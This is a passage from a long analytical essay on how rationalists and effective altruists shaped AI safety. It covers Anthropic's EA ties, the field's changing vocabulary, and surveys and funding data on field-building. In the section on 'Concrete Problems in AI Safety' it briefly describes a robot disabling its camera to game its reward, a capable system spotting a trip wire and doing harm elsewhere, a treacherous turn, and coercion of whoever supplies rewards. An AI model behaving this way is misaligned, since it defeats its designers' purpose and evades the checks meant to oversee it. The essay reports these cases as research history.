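Ngo's view suits a researcher choosing which ideas to study, because a good idea is worth finding even if its inventor is too sure of it. Shah's view suits donors and governments, who must divide money between dangers or decide how much economic growth to give up for safety. Those decisions depend heavily on how likely each danger is, and Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to trust his estimates.

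Garfinkel adds that being early can be a warning sign. Someone may reach a belief before everyone else by being more confident than the evidence justifies, and may then become attached to it. He compares Yudkowsky to the first person who took seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory. That person may have been right to raise the theory when others dismissed it, but that doesn't make them the best judge of whether it is true. Someone who was persuaded later has at least shown that they can change their mind. Karnofsky, for example, publicly criticised Yudkowsky's institute, later came to take AI risk seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive.

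### Rival heirs

People inside AI safety also use the record of early warnings against one another. The conference that Matthews attended in 2015 included people now on both sides of the dispute about a pause. Soares, who spoke on the main panel, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and wants the AI race to stop. Olah and Askell went to Anthropic, which is competing in that race. Both sides can truthfully say that they took the danger seriously before almost anyone else.

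Supporters of a pause can quote the founding texts. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that it would be acceptable to fail at both AI and friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI but fail to make it friendly. They see the companies as doing what the early texts warned against. Some add that safety researchers at the companies have kept quiet to avoid a fight with their friends, and have lost any claim to the tradition.

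People at the companies can quote these texts too. Yudkowsky called AI a "positive and negative" factor in the title of his chapter because he thought it might also protect humanity from other catastrophes, and his institute originally planned to build AI. People at the companies can also claim to have understood the technology better. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj writes that many of Dario Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI doubted his plan to scale up its models, and some wanted to go more gradually, but he insisted. The plan worked, though henryaj doubts that this was good for the world.

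Outsiders find the resemblance easier to see. The campaign group PauseAI and safety insiders both condemned a violent attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* then pointed out that the attacker's motives came from the same "doomer" canon that had inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

Others claim to have discussed these ideas earlier. Max More of the Extropy Institute complained on the newsletter site of Roots of Progress that people now treat as prophetic many ideas that his mailing list was discussing in the early 1990s. He has a point, but others could make the same complaint about him, because Turing, Wiener and Good came decades before him. Yudkowsky, Salamon and their colleagues at MIRI acknowledged part of this debt in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which begins by crediting Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

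Credit for the early warnings is easier to divide by idea than by faction. Yudkowsky and Bostrom deserve much of it for working out how a capable AI could go wrong, and Amodei deserves some for seeing how people would build one. The case for a pause depends on whether researchers can learn to control these systems while companies keep making them stronger. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about that, and neither man's correct forecasts so far were about it.

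## AI companies and professional researchers: the origins played down

Critics, officials and rationalists all bring up where AI safety came from because it helps their case. Doing so seldom helps people who do safety work at AI companies. When journalists ask, some of them say they don't belong to the rationalist movement. Many more use newer terms and cite newer papers, which attracts less attention but has probably done more to separate the field from its past.

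### Denials of membership

In March 2025, Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," she answered. "I don't identify with that terminology." She thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, the philosopher who works on Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

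Wired had good reason to ask, because in January Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder and Daniela Amodei's husband, to help with its safety strategy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not announced the hiring, but Karnofsky listed the job on his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed it.

On 30 March, burner2 (2025), a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum, compared the remarks to Wired with a list of Anthropic's ties to EA. The post's title, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, borrows wording that OpenAI's board used about Sam Altman when it fired him in 2023. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Oxford giving pledge and Askell the 67th. Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and he once shared a house with Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano while he and Christiano were technical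 advisers to Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of EA's largest donors, all invested early in Anthropic. A trust with considerable power over the company then had three members: the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

burner2 didn't mind the Amodeis declining the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak. Daniela Amodei could have said that many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles.

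Some of these ties matter much more than others. The pledge Dario Amodei signed in 2010, as an unknown graduate student, committed him to give away a tenth of his income and shows nothing about his views on AI. His work for Open Philanthropy is more relevant, since the foundation was deciding which AI safety research to fund. His closest documented contact with the rationalists was a 2013 conversation, missing from burner2's list, in which he, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt discussed the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

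Journalists have since found more pledgers. Madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, counts at least 50 among Anthropic's current and former employees, investors and executives. Fifty isn't many for a company with thousands of staff, but they include three of its seven founders (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark) and Amodei's chief of staff, who have more influence than the average employee.

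The post drew 88 comments, and the defenders made some good points. Lorenzo Buonanno argued that people were confusing EA as membership of a particular social scene with EA as a wish to do good effectively. He thought the Amodeis were disclaiming only the first. Many of the ties were more than ten years old, and at least one other early pledger had publicly given up on the movement. Another commenter pointed out that the title alleged a pattern while the post relied on a couple of short quotations from one article.

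An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who also did, thought the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but much less so than an actual EA organisation. The employee wrote that the Wired quotations were misleading on their own, but that it is very hard to look good when a journalist searches your past statements for hypocrisy.

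burner2 replied that the remarks could be literally true and still mislead. A stranger to the subject would picture a company like Google, where an employee might meet the odd effective altruist in the cafeteria. This seems right. Daniela Amodei may well not be an expert, but one commenter quoted her 2017 wedding website, which described the couple as "excited about effective altruism". Others thought it a low blow to cite a wedding website, and in most disputes it would be. Here it is relevant only because she had told a journalist that she hardly knew the subject.

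burner2 was on weaker ground in concluding that Anthropic had "made a communications decision" to distance itself. That may be true, but two people's answers to one journalist don't establish a company policy.

Daniela Amodei gave a better answer in 2026, when she told Time magazine that some people overlap with a political ideology without having "a political affiliation", and that this was closer to how she saw it. By making this comparison, she admitted that the ideas are shared, which she had not done in her remarks to Wired.

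Dario Amodei still distances himself from the movement. In October 2026, an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he "says he is not part of it", and Curi and Caputo found similar denials in his earlier interviews. He is much more open about the movement's practices. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and he criticised rich people in technology who think philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless. Kahn (2026) singles out this passage in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei also does not disown the movement's fear of AI. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that when he was asked on CNN in September 2026 about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might kill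 everyone, he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He refused to put a number on the danger because he thinks it depends on what companies and governments do next.

All these questions and answers were about EA rather than rationalism. Someone could truthfully deny being an effective altruist and still have learned most of what they know about AI risk on LessWrong.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI security"

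The field's vocabulary has changed several times, for different reasons. Yudkowsky first called the goal "Friendly AI", but "friendly" suggests good manners, and he had to keep explaining that he meant something else.

The term "alignment" came from a university researcher, Stuart Russell, who argued in 2014 that AI researchers should stop pursuing intelligence for its own sake and try to build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He wanted them to treat this as an ordinary part of their job, as fusion researchers treat containment. Yudkowsky later credited Russell with coining the phrase "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, had adopted the word by the end of 2014, when it published a research agenda that called a machine "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. MIRI was the oldest rationalist organisation in the field and had no reason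 to hide its origins from its readers when it took up the term.

The meaning of "alignment" then narrowed. Christiano, who had called his 2015 blog "AI Control", proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By 2022 researchers at OpenAI were using the word for training language models to follow users' instructions. Each change made the problem easier to work on. But Yudkowsky had wanted a machine that would be good for humanity, and an AI that does whatever its user wants could be very bad for everyone else. The newer meaning also gives a customer who reads that a chatbot is "well aligned" no reason to think of extinction.

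The term "AI safety" has a separate history. Around 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called for "AI safety engineering". He thought it was a mistake to try to teach machines ethics, and that engineers should instead prove a system safe before anyone used it. By 2016 the shorter phrase was common enough that Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treated it as the public's name for their subject, which they preferred to call "accident risk".

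Governments made the latest change. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

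The British change brought the country's institute closer to the catastrophic risks that rationalists care about most, though both changes can look like a further retreat from the rationalists. Britain dropped bias, a concern of AI safety in the broad sense, which has no rationalist origins.

Some rationalists dislike how the words "safety" and "alignment" are now used. Yudkowsky came to think that companies had stretched both terms until they no longer referred to the danger he had in mind. He and others began to write, only half joking, about "AI notkilleveryoneism".

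### The robot in the office

Professional researchers also changed the problem, most influentially in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Four of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, appear earlier in this history. The paper defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a real AI system. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office.

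"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a cleaning robot to sort accidents by what went wrong. First, the designer may have given the robot the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. A robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess may switch off its camera. Second, the designer may know the right goal but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Third, the goal may be right and the robot may still do harm while it learns, for instance by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket. It may also do harm when it moves from an office to a factory, where the methods it learned in the office are dangerous.

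The camera example closely resembles Yudkowsky's story of the AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In both, the machine satisfies the measure its designers chose but defeats the purpose behind it. Amodei and colleagues presented the problem without the galactic scale or superhuman power, in a form that a graduate student could study.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly leaves out the scenario of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. It says that public discussion had dwelt on that scenario, and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It says that invoking the scenario is not needed and can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and cites two critics of Bostrom in support.

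Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" surveys related work, including that of the "Futurist Community", which it describes as academics and non-profits worried about the long-term effects of AI. It names Bostrom's institute at Oxford and MIRI. It credits MIRI with studying several of the paper's own problems, including a machine tampering with the source of its own reward, but "at a more philosophical level" and with little attention to modern machine learning. The paragraph on this community cites 11 of the paper's 170 references, including Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, which the paper also cites on its first page.

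The older literature is cited, but it is easy to miss. In their discussion of side effects, Amodei and colleagues credit an informal treatment of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The reference gives the title, "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed", and the year, 2012, but not the place of publication, which was LessWrong. The omission may have been deliberate, since they give web addresses for blog posts by three of the paper's authors, but it may also have been careless, because several ordinary scientific papers in the list lack a place of publication too.

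"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Karnofsky, Toby Ord, who co-founded the Oxford giving pledge, and Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher whose work it cites. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Anyone who knew these names in 2016 could have seen how close the two worlds were, but most machine-learning researchers wouldn't have known them.

Some of the stranger worries also survived in mild forms. Amodei and colleagues suggest leaving a deliberate weakness in a system as a "trip wire" that sets off an alarm if the machine exploits it. They add that a sufficiently capable machine might recognize the trap and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere. Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on the same ability. Amodei and colleagues also note that a machine could have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its rewards.

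The biggest difference is over whether mistakes can be corrected. Yudkowsky feared that the first serious failure would also be the last. Amodei and colleagues write that designers can usually correct today's failures as they go, without too much harm, though they expect this to get harder as machines become more capable. They can therefore propose experiments, which would be impossible for the galaxy of smiling faces. For example, a researcher could put a simulated agent in a room full of vases, ask it to move a block, rearrange the vases each time, and see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to.

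### How later company papers cite it

Later writers can start from a paper like this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report led by Google DeepMind researchers, takes its list of accident problems from "Concrete Problems" and reuses its example of a cleaning robot. It then turns to a 2022 survey that widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on society. A student who follows those references back arrives at a Google paper from 2016 and may stop there. This requires no concealment, because scientists normally cite the most useful recent statement of a problem and leave out the history.

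However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, returned to extreme scenarios. It aims to prevent harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity. The paper distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the AI doesn't know it is doing harm. It concentrates on misalignment and on deliberate misuse by people. The robot that puts a wet mop in a socket would be making a mistake, so that case falls largely outside the paper's plan.

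In less than ten years, the central problem in a major company paper had moved from the office robot back towards the problem Yudkowsky described. But Shah and colleagues rely on training, monitoring and testing real models, while MIRI in 2016 was mostly proving theorems about idealised ones.

### Reasons to keep a distance

A company researcher could defend playing down these origins. The claims now rest on experiments, and the vase experiment gives the same result whether or not the person running it has read the Sequences. Describing the field's early history on mailing lists would take up space and give hostile readers something other than the results to argue about. Many of the people now doing this work never belonged to the movement, and it would be odd to hold them responsible for it.

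Labels are also a poor guide to an organisation. The Anthropic employee on the EA Forum pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from effective altruists. In the same discussion, one effective altruist wanted EA conferences to exclude Anthropic and EA job boards to stop listing its vacancies. The label therefore doesn't show whether someone wants to work at Anthropic or protest against it. Another commenter compared a company that happens to employ many Mormons with one that calls itself a Mormon company. The second has told its staff and customers what to expect, and Anthropic may reasonably not want to make that kind of promise.

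A commenter who had recruited for EA organisations said several people had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want strangers criticising their private lives on the forum.

### What readers lose

These are good reasons not to put "effective altruist" on the company's website, but much weaker reasons to be vague when somebody asks about the ties. A reader who doesn't know about them may miss something important about money, motives or assumptions.

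Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that the Anthropic founders' ties to effective altruism matter, whatever they call themselves, because those ties suggest which causes will receive their money. A headline in Fortune's *Dario Amodei*, a listing of the magazine's articles about him, put the seven founders' combined stake in the company at $200 billion in October 2026. They have promised to give away 80%, which would be $160 billion at that valuation.

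AI safety is likely to be one of the causes that Anthropic employees' donations support. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, raises the possibility that donations from an AI company's employees could become the main source of funds for the organisations that are supposed to oversee it. An evaluator funded this way might hesitate to publish a damning report on Anthropic, because it could reduce its donors' goodwill and the value of their shares. A commenter on burner2's post had already worried that advocates might go easy on Anthropic or be especially hard on OpenAI. These conflicts of interest don't have to involve bad faith, but an official who believes that Anthropic has little to do with EA won't think to ask about them.

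Motives and assumptions are harder to measure. burner2 quotes a company value, that Anthropic tries to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". Many readers would take this for the usual uplifting corporate language, but someone familiar with longtermism would know to ask how much weight the company gives to people who don't exist yet, and whether it would accept harm to people now for their sake. The answers aren't clear from the phrase, which may not have a longtermist meaning at all.

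"Concrete Problems" has a similar gap. It says that AI is advancing quickly but not how soon to expect machines powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A month before it appeared, Karnofsky had written that he saw at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within twenty years. Its authors may or may not have agreed with him, but a reader deciding whether to fund this work over, say, research on privacy would have wanted to know their view.

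Open Philanthropy disclosed such ties without fuss when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its public description of the grant stated that Dario Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Readers could then judge the grant for themselves. Daniela Amodei disclosed far less in her remarks to Wired eight years later.

Vague answers can also backfire. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the interview had exposed an influence "previously kept well hidden". Most of the evidence had been public for years, but Anthropic's earlier answers made the influence easier to present as a secret. Those answers also didn't protect the company from the administration's attacks that September.

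### Did they want to look respectable?

SE Gyges treats it as a fact that people in AI safety hide their debt to Yudkowsky so that officials will take them seriously. This is better treated as a hypothesis, since the language may instead have changed along with the field's people and methods.

Anthropic has a motive to play down these origins. Curi and Caputo report that when its staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Another Fortune headline from October 2026 lists Amodei's reputation among the risks the company described to investors. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argue that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how people in EA justify their work. But a motive doesn't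 show that anyone acted on it, and people who have really moved on from a movement also dislike being called strange because of it.

Daniela Amodei's remarks to Wired are the best evidence for the hypothesis. A change of methods can't explain them, because she was describing how well she knew a movement whose best-known charity evaluator her husband had co-founded. Her answer to Time was more accurate, although her ties had not changed. The mockery that followed the Wired article is one likely reason, and Time may also have given her more room to explain. Employees on the forum, who had less to lose, spoke more freely about the connection than the executives did.

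"Concrete Problems" fits both explanations about equally well. Researchers could have called MIRI "futurist", quoted Bostrom's critics and written about an office robot because they wanted their colleagues' approval, or because they honestly thought that MIRI's approach was leading nowhere and that experiments would teach them more. The citations to Yudkowsky are slight evidence against concealment, since the argument didn't need them and they would have been easy to leave out. The paper also names two of its authors' own informal essays on AI safety as inspirations.

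The return of extreme scenarios doesn't settle the matter either. By 2025 ministers and Nobel laureates were discussing human extinction, so a researcher who cared mainly about respectability could safely do the same. Researchers also had much more capable models to study, which is a good reason to take those scenarios more seriously.

The name changes support the hypothesis least. Russell wanted AI researchers to accept responsibility for what they built, Yampolskiy wanted proof of safety, and the two governments had political reasons unrelated to LessWrong. Better evidence would have to come from the time when people chose their words, such as drafts of the 2016 paper that still referred to superintelligence, or instructions to Anthropic's staff on how to answer questions about EA.

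## How much of the field rationalists built

Critics who see AI safety as the product of a strange movement and rationalists who are proud of that movement agree that it created the field. Company researchers who leave the movement out of their papers give the impression that it mattered much less. How much of the field rationalists built depends first on what people mean by "the field".

### The field in the broad sense

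If AI safety means all work to prevent harm from AI, rationalists built only a small part of it. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, dropping papers that weren't motivated by a clear need for safe AI or that applied to only one narrow use.

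The 383 papers deal largely with problems familiar to any engineer. The words in their titles and abstracts form four clusters: trust and accountability, keeping a learning machine within limits while it controls something, making classifiers reliable, and defending them against inputs designed to fool them. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk, the most common was bad or unusual data, such as mislabelled examples, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour. Influential papers of that rarest type are about whether a rational agent would let people correct it and what an agent might do if it could change its own code. MIRI worked on both questions for years.

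Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety naturally extends older work on the safety of technologies such as aircraft and medicines. But similar aims don't show that one field grew out of another, any more than Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" shows that the Extropians learned from him. They also acknowledge that their search left out LessWrong, its more selective technical offshoot the Alignment Forum, and most preprints. Rationalists publish much of their work there, so they were bound to look marginal. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has little to do with superintelligence, but it can't show who built the part of the field that studies superintelligence.

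In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that everyone should use the broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. This matters because a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority, who counts as an expert and whom governments consult.

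This is an argument about which definition would be best. If everyone adopted the broad definition, the rationalists' share of "AI safety" would shrink, but the history of what they did would stay the same. The causal claim is plausible only for the narrow field, which works on catastrophic harm from advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, that field had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

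### Credit for the difference made

Counterfactual credit is credit for what would have been different without a group. If the narrow field would have formed five years later without the rationalists, they deserve credit only for making it form five years earlier and for whatever they changed about its character, such as its priorities or habits of argument.

How much a five-year head start matters depends on what makes the field grow. 80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew 3,000% from 2017 to 2025, which means it doubled about every 19 months. If the field had started five years later and grown at the same rate, it would have had about 120 people in 2025 instead of 1,000, and the rationalists could take credit for the other 880. But many people joined because ChatGPT alarmed them. If they would have joined anyway, the field might still have reached 700 people by 2025, and the rationalists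 could take credit for 300 people and whatever the field learned in its early years.

80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to language models but doubts the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment and training. It does that kind of work itself, so it has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

Shares of counterfactual credit can add up to more than 100%. A student might start worrying about AI because of Yudkowsky's essays and then find a safety job through an EA group. If she wouldn't have entered the field without both, each gets full counterfactual credit for her career. Evidence that EA did a lot for the field therefore doesn't necessarily show that the rationalists did little.

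### Ideas

The rationalists' strongest claim to having built the field rests on its ideas. Somebody would have warned about dangerous machines without them, since Wiener and others already had. But without the rationalists, a research programme on what a superintelligence should value, and on whether it would let people correct it, would have been much less likely to appear in the 2000s, when most AI researchers thought such machines were too far off to study.

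Stuart Russell is the obvious candidate to have started such a programme without the rationalists, because he was eminent and by 2014 was telling his colleagues to work on the problem. But he wasn't independent of the rationalists, since the 2010 edition of the textbook he co-wrote already discussed Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI". Bostrom is harder to classify. He had belonged to the same mailing list as Yudkowsky and wrote for the same blog, but he was an academic philosopher with his own institute, and he would probably have written about superintelligence even if LessWrong had never existed.

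The questions early rationalist writers raised have lasted better than their answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. But nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments like those in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, pointed out that the early writers had imagined a machine reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's models get most of their ability from huge amounts of human data. If such a model seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people.

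Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists. He said that when MIRI did most of its abstract work, there were no capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. MIRI's researchers might have made a fuller defence, but none of those approached for interviews were available. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, so the counts of seven and nine shouldn't be read as percentages of the field.

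I estimate that researchers took up the field's central questions roughly five to ten years earlier because of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and I think few of the two men's technical methods are still in use. I would lower that figure a great deal if someone found letters or lecture notes in which Russell worked out the problem before he had read either of them.

### People

Two surveys asked people how they came to the field, and both suggest that EA did more of the recruiting than the rationalists.

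Open Philanthropy ran the earlier survey in autumn 2020. It invited people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to do a lot of good, most of them involved in longtermist work, which is broader than AI safety. At most 217 people answered any one question. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the influences that did best across several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student groups, Bostrom's institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, were in a second tier.

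Respondents also criticised rationalist organisations and writings more often than other organisations and writings. The true gap may be larger because, as Rose notes, the survey would have missed anyone who was put off completely.

The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed 329 people in 2023. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published the answers to a question that asked people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. The most common answers divide fairly well between the two movements:

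| Mostly EA | Mentions | Mostly rationalist | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 |
| EA conferences | 38 | Scott Alexander's blog | 9 |
| Books and essays by MacAskill, Singer and Ord | 43 | ESPR, a rationality summer camp | 7 |

EA influences were mentioned 229 times and rationalist ones 68 times, a ratio of more than three to one. Some of the university groups were about AI safety rather than EA, but the ratio is still about two to one without any of them. However, Yudkowsky was the most frequently named author by a wide margin.

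The survey has an obvious bias. The foundation funds many of the programmes in the EA column, it found some respondents through organisations that do recruiting, and people may have named its grantees because they knew who was asking. Bergal points out these problems and adds that the answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022. More people now come across AI safety without going through EA.

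A limit of four answers may also hide influences from long ago. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and found both LessWrong and EA through it. He later went to a rationality camp, got involved with the Cambridge EA group and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. Until then he had expected to go into finance. Ryan Kidd, who directs the training programme MATS, read the same story at school, but he didn't expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through EA around 2020. A list of influences would look much the same for both, even though the story may have been essential for Nanda and almost irrelevant for Kidd.

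EA probably did most of the recruiting between about 2015 and 2022, often using arguments from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Neither survey provides much evidence about the years before EA existed, when almost everyone working on the subject was a rationalist or transhumanist. It would be better to ask a random sample of people who have published on catastrophic AI risk what they would have done without either movement. If most said they would have entered the field within a year or two anyway, both movements would deserve much less credit.

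### Money

Rationalist money is now a small part of AI safety funding. One version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's donors, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, another EA funder, gave $60 million in 2025. Manifund says many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

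Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is the closest thing to a large rationalist funder, though Tallinn also belongs to the EA world. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, 86% of it for AI. The AI share, about $29 million, is a fourteenth of what Coefficient Giving spent. The gap can be even wider for a single organisation. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a research group, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $451,000 from Tallinn's fund in the same month.

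Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, gives a lower figure for the foundation's grants, just over $205 million since January 2024, but seems to count only one programme. Even on that figure, Coefficient Giving is far larger than Tallinn's fund.

Some of the newer money comes from neither movement. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences among the funders, along with Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund's digest lists it as giving $250 million in 2026.

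However, annual totals understate how much the first donors mattered. When Peter Thiel backed a $100,000 matching campaign for Yudkowsky's institute in early 2006, almost nobody else was funding this work, so the institute would have had trouble replacing him. Today, by contrast, a charity that loses $100,000 can apply to a dozen funders.

Grant records also can't show who persuaded the donors. Holden Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 but was directing large sums to AI safety a few years later. The rationalists deserve indirect credit for hundreds of millions of dollars of EA money if their arguments changed his mind, but little if progress in neural networks would have changed it anyway. Open Philanthropy's internal memos from 2013 to 2015 would be the best evidence on this, since people writing at the time had less reason to simplify the story.

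### Institutions

The rationalists' most durable institution is probably LessWrong, where many safety researchers still publish first. Most of the field's other institutions have different or mixed origins. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, began as a part-time project by Stanford students. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not exist without MATS. Rationalists didn't found Apollo, but they influenced it a good deal. Someone had handed Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, mentored him at MATS.

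Claims about an institution's impact need the same care as claims about a movement's. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from the training organisation BlueDot Impact now have full-time jobs in AI safety. It assumes for illustration that the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with about 100 careers. The method is sensible, but the 10% is a guess. The figure of 1,000 also nearly equals 80,000 Hours' estimate for the whole field in 2025, so either the two figures use different definitions of a safety job or the field has grown very fast since.

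Co-authorship records give a less subjective picture. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, by 20,690 authors. They mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

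Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the collaborations they counted were between two people on the same side. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of same-side collaborations rose to 90.7%, so contact between the groups depends on fairly few people.

These numbers probably make the division look sharper than it is. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent if Roytburg and Miller either left those authors out or assigned each to one side. Either choice would hide many of the people who work on both subjects.

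The study also doesn't identify anyone as a rationalist or an effective altruist. Roytburg and Miller write, as background, that AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and that EA heavily influences it, but they didn't test either claim. A separate safety network could have formed because a close-knit movement built the field, which would fit Ahmed and colleagues' account of the community, or because people write papers with others who share their methods. Matching the authors' names against LessWrong accounts, MATS alumni and EA grants would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if the matched authors turned out to connect the rest of the safety network.

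Based on all four kinds of evidence, I would guess that the narrow field would have formed three to eight years later without the rationalists. By the early 2020s, language models would have alarmed enough eminent people to start it.

### Better habits of reasoning

Some rationalists think their most important contribution was to how people in the field think. They can easily imagine an AI safety movement whose members repeated whatever slogans spread best, avoided disagreeing with their allies and were too frightened to think carefully. On this view, the field avoided this because its founders had spent years writing about probability, evidence and self-deception before most of its members arrived.

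The objection is that most communities think they are unusually virtuous. Rationalists can reply that groups often get better at what they set out to do, so a group devoted to reasoning well may well have improved at it. That is possible, but a group's own opinion of its reasoning is poor evidence, because people who reason badly often think they reason well.

Selection is another problem, because people who already cared about evidence may have been drawn to LessWrong rather than learning to care about it there. GiveWell's analysts also brought their own careful habits, such as publishing their mistakes, and the field might have picked these up without the rationalists.

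The evidence beyond the community's own opinion is mixed. The better forecasts show that some members reason well about AI, but not where they learned to. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of the 17 experts thought the field was too insular, and several complained of too little independent thought. Transformer describes a 2023 LessWrong post in which the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual academic venues. They said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The community should have been more worried by the first reason if it took its own essays on self-deception seriously.

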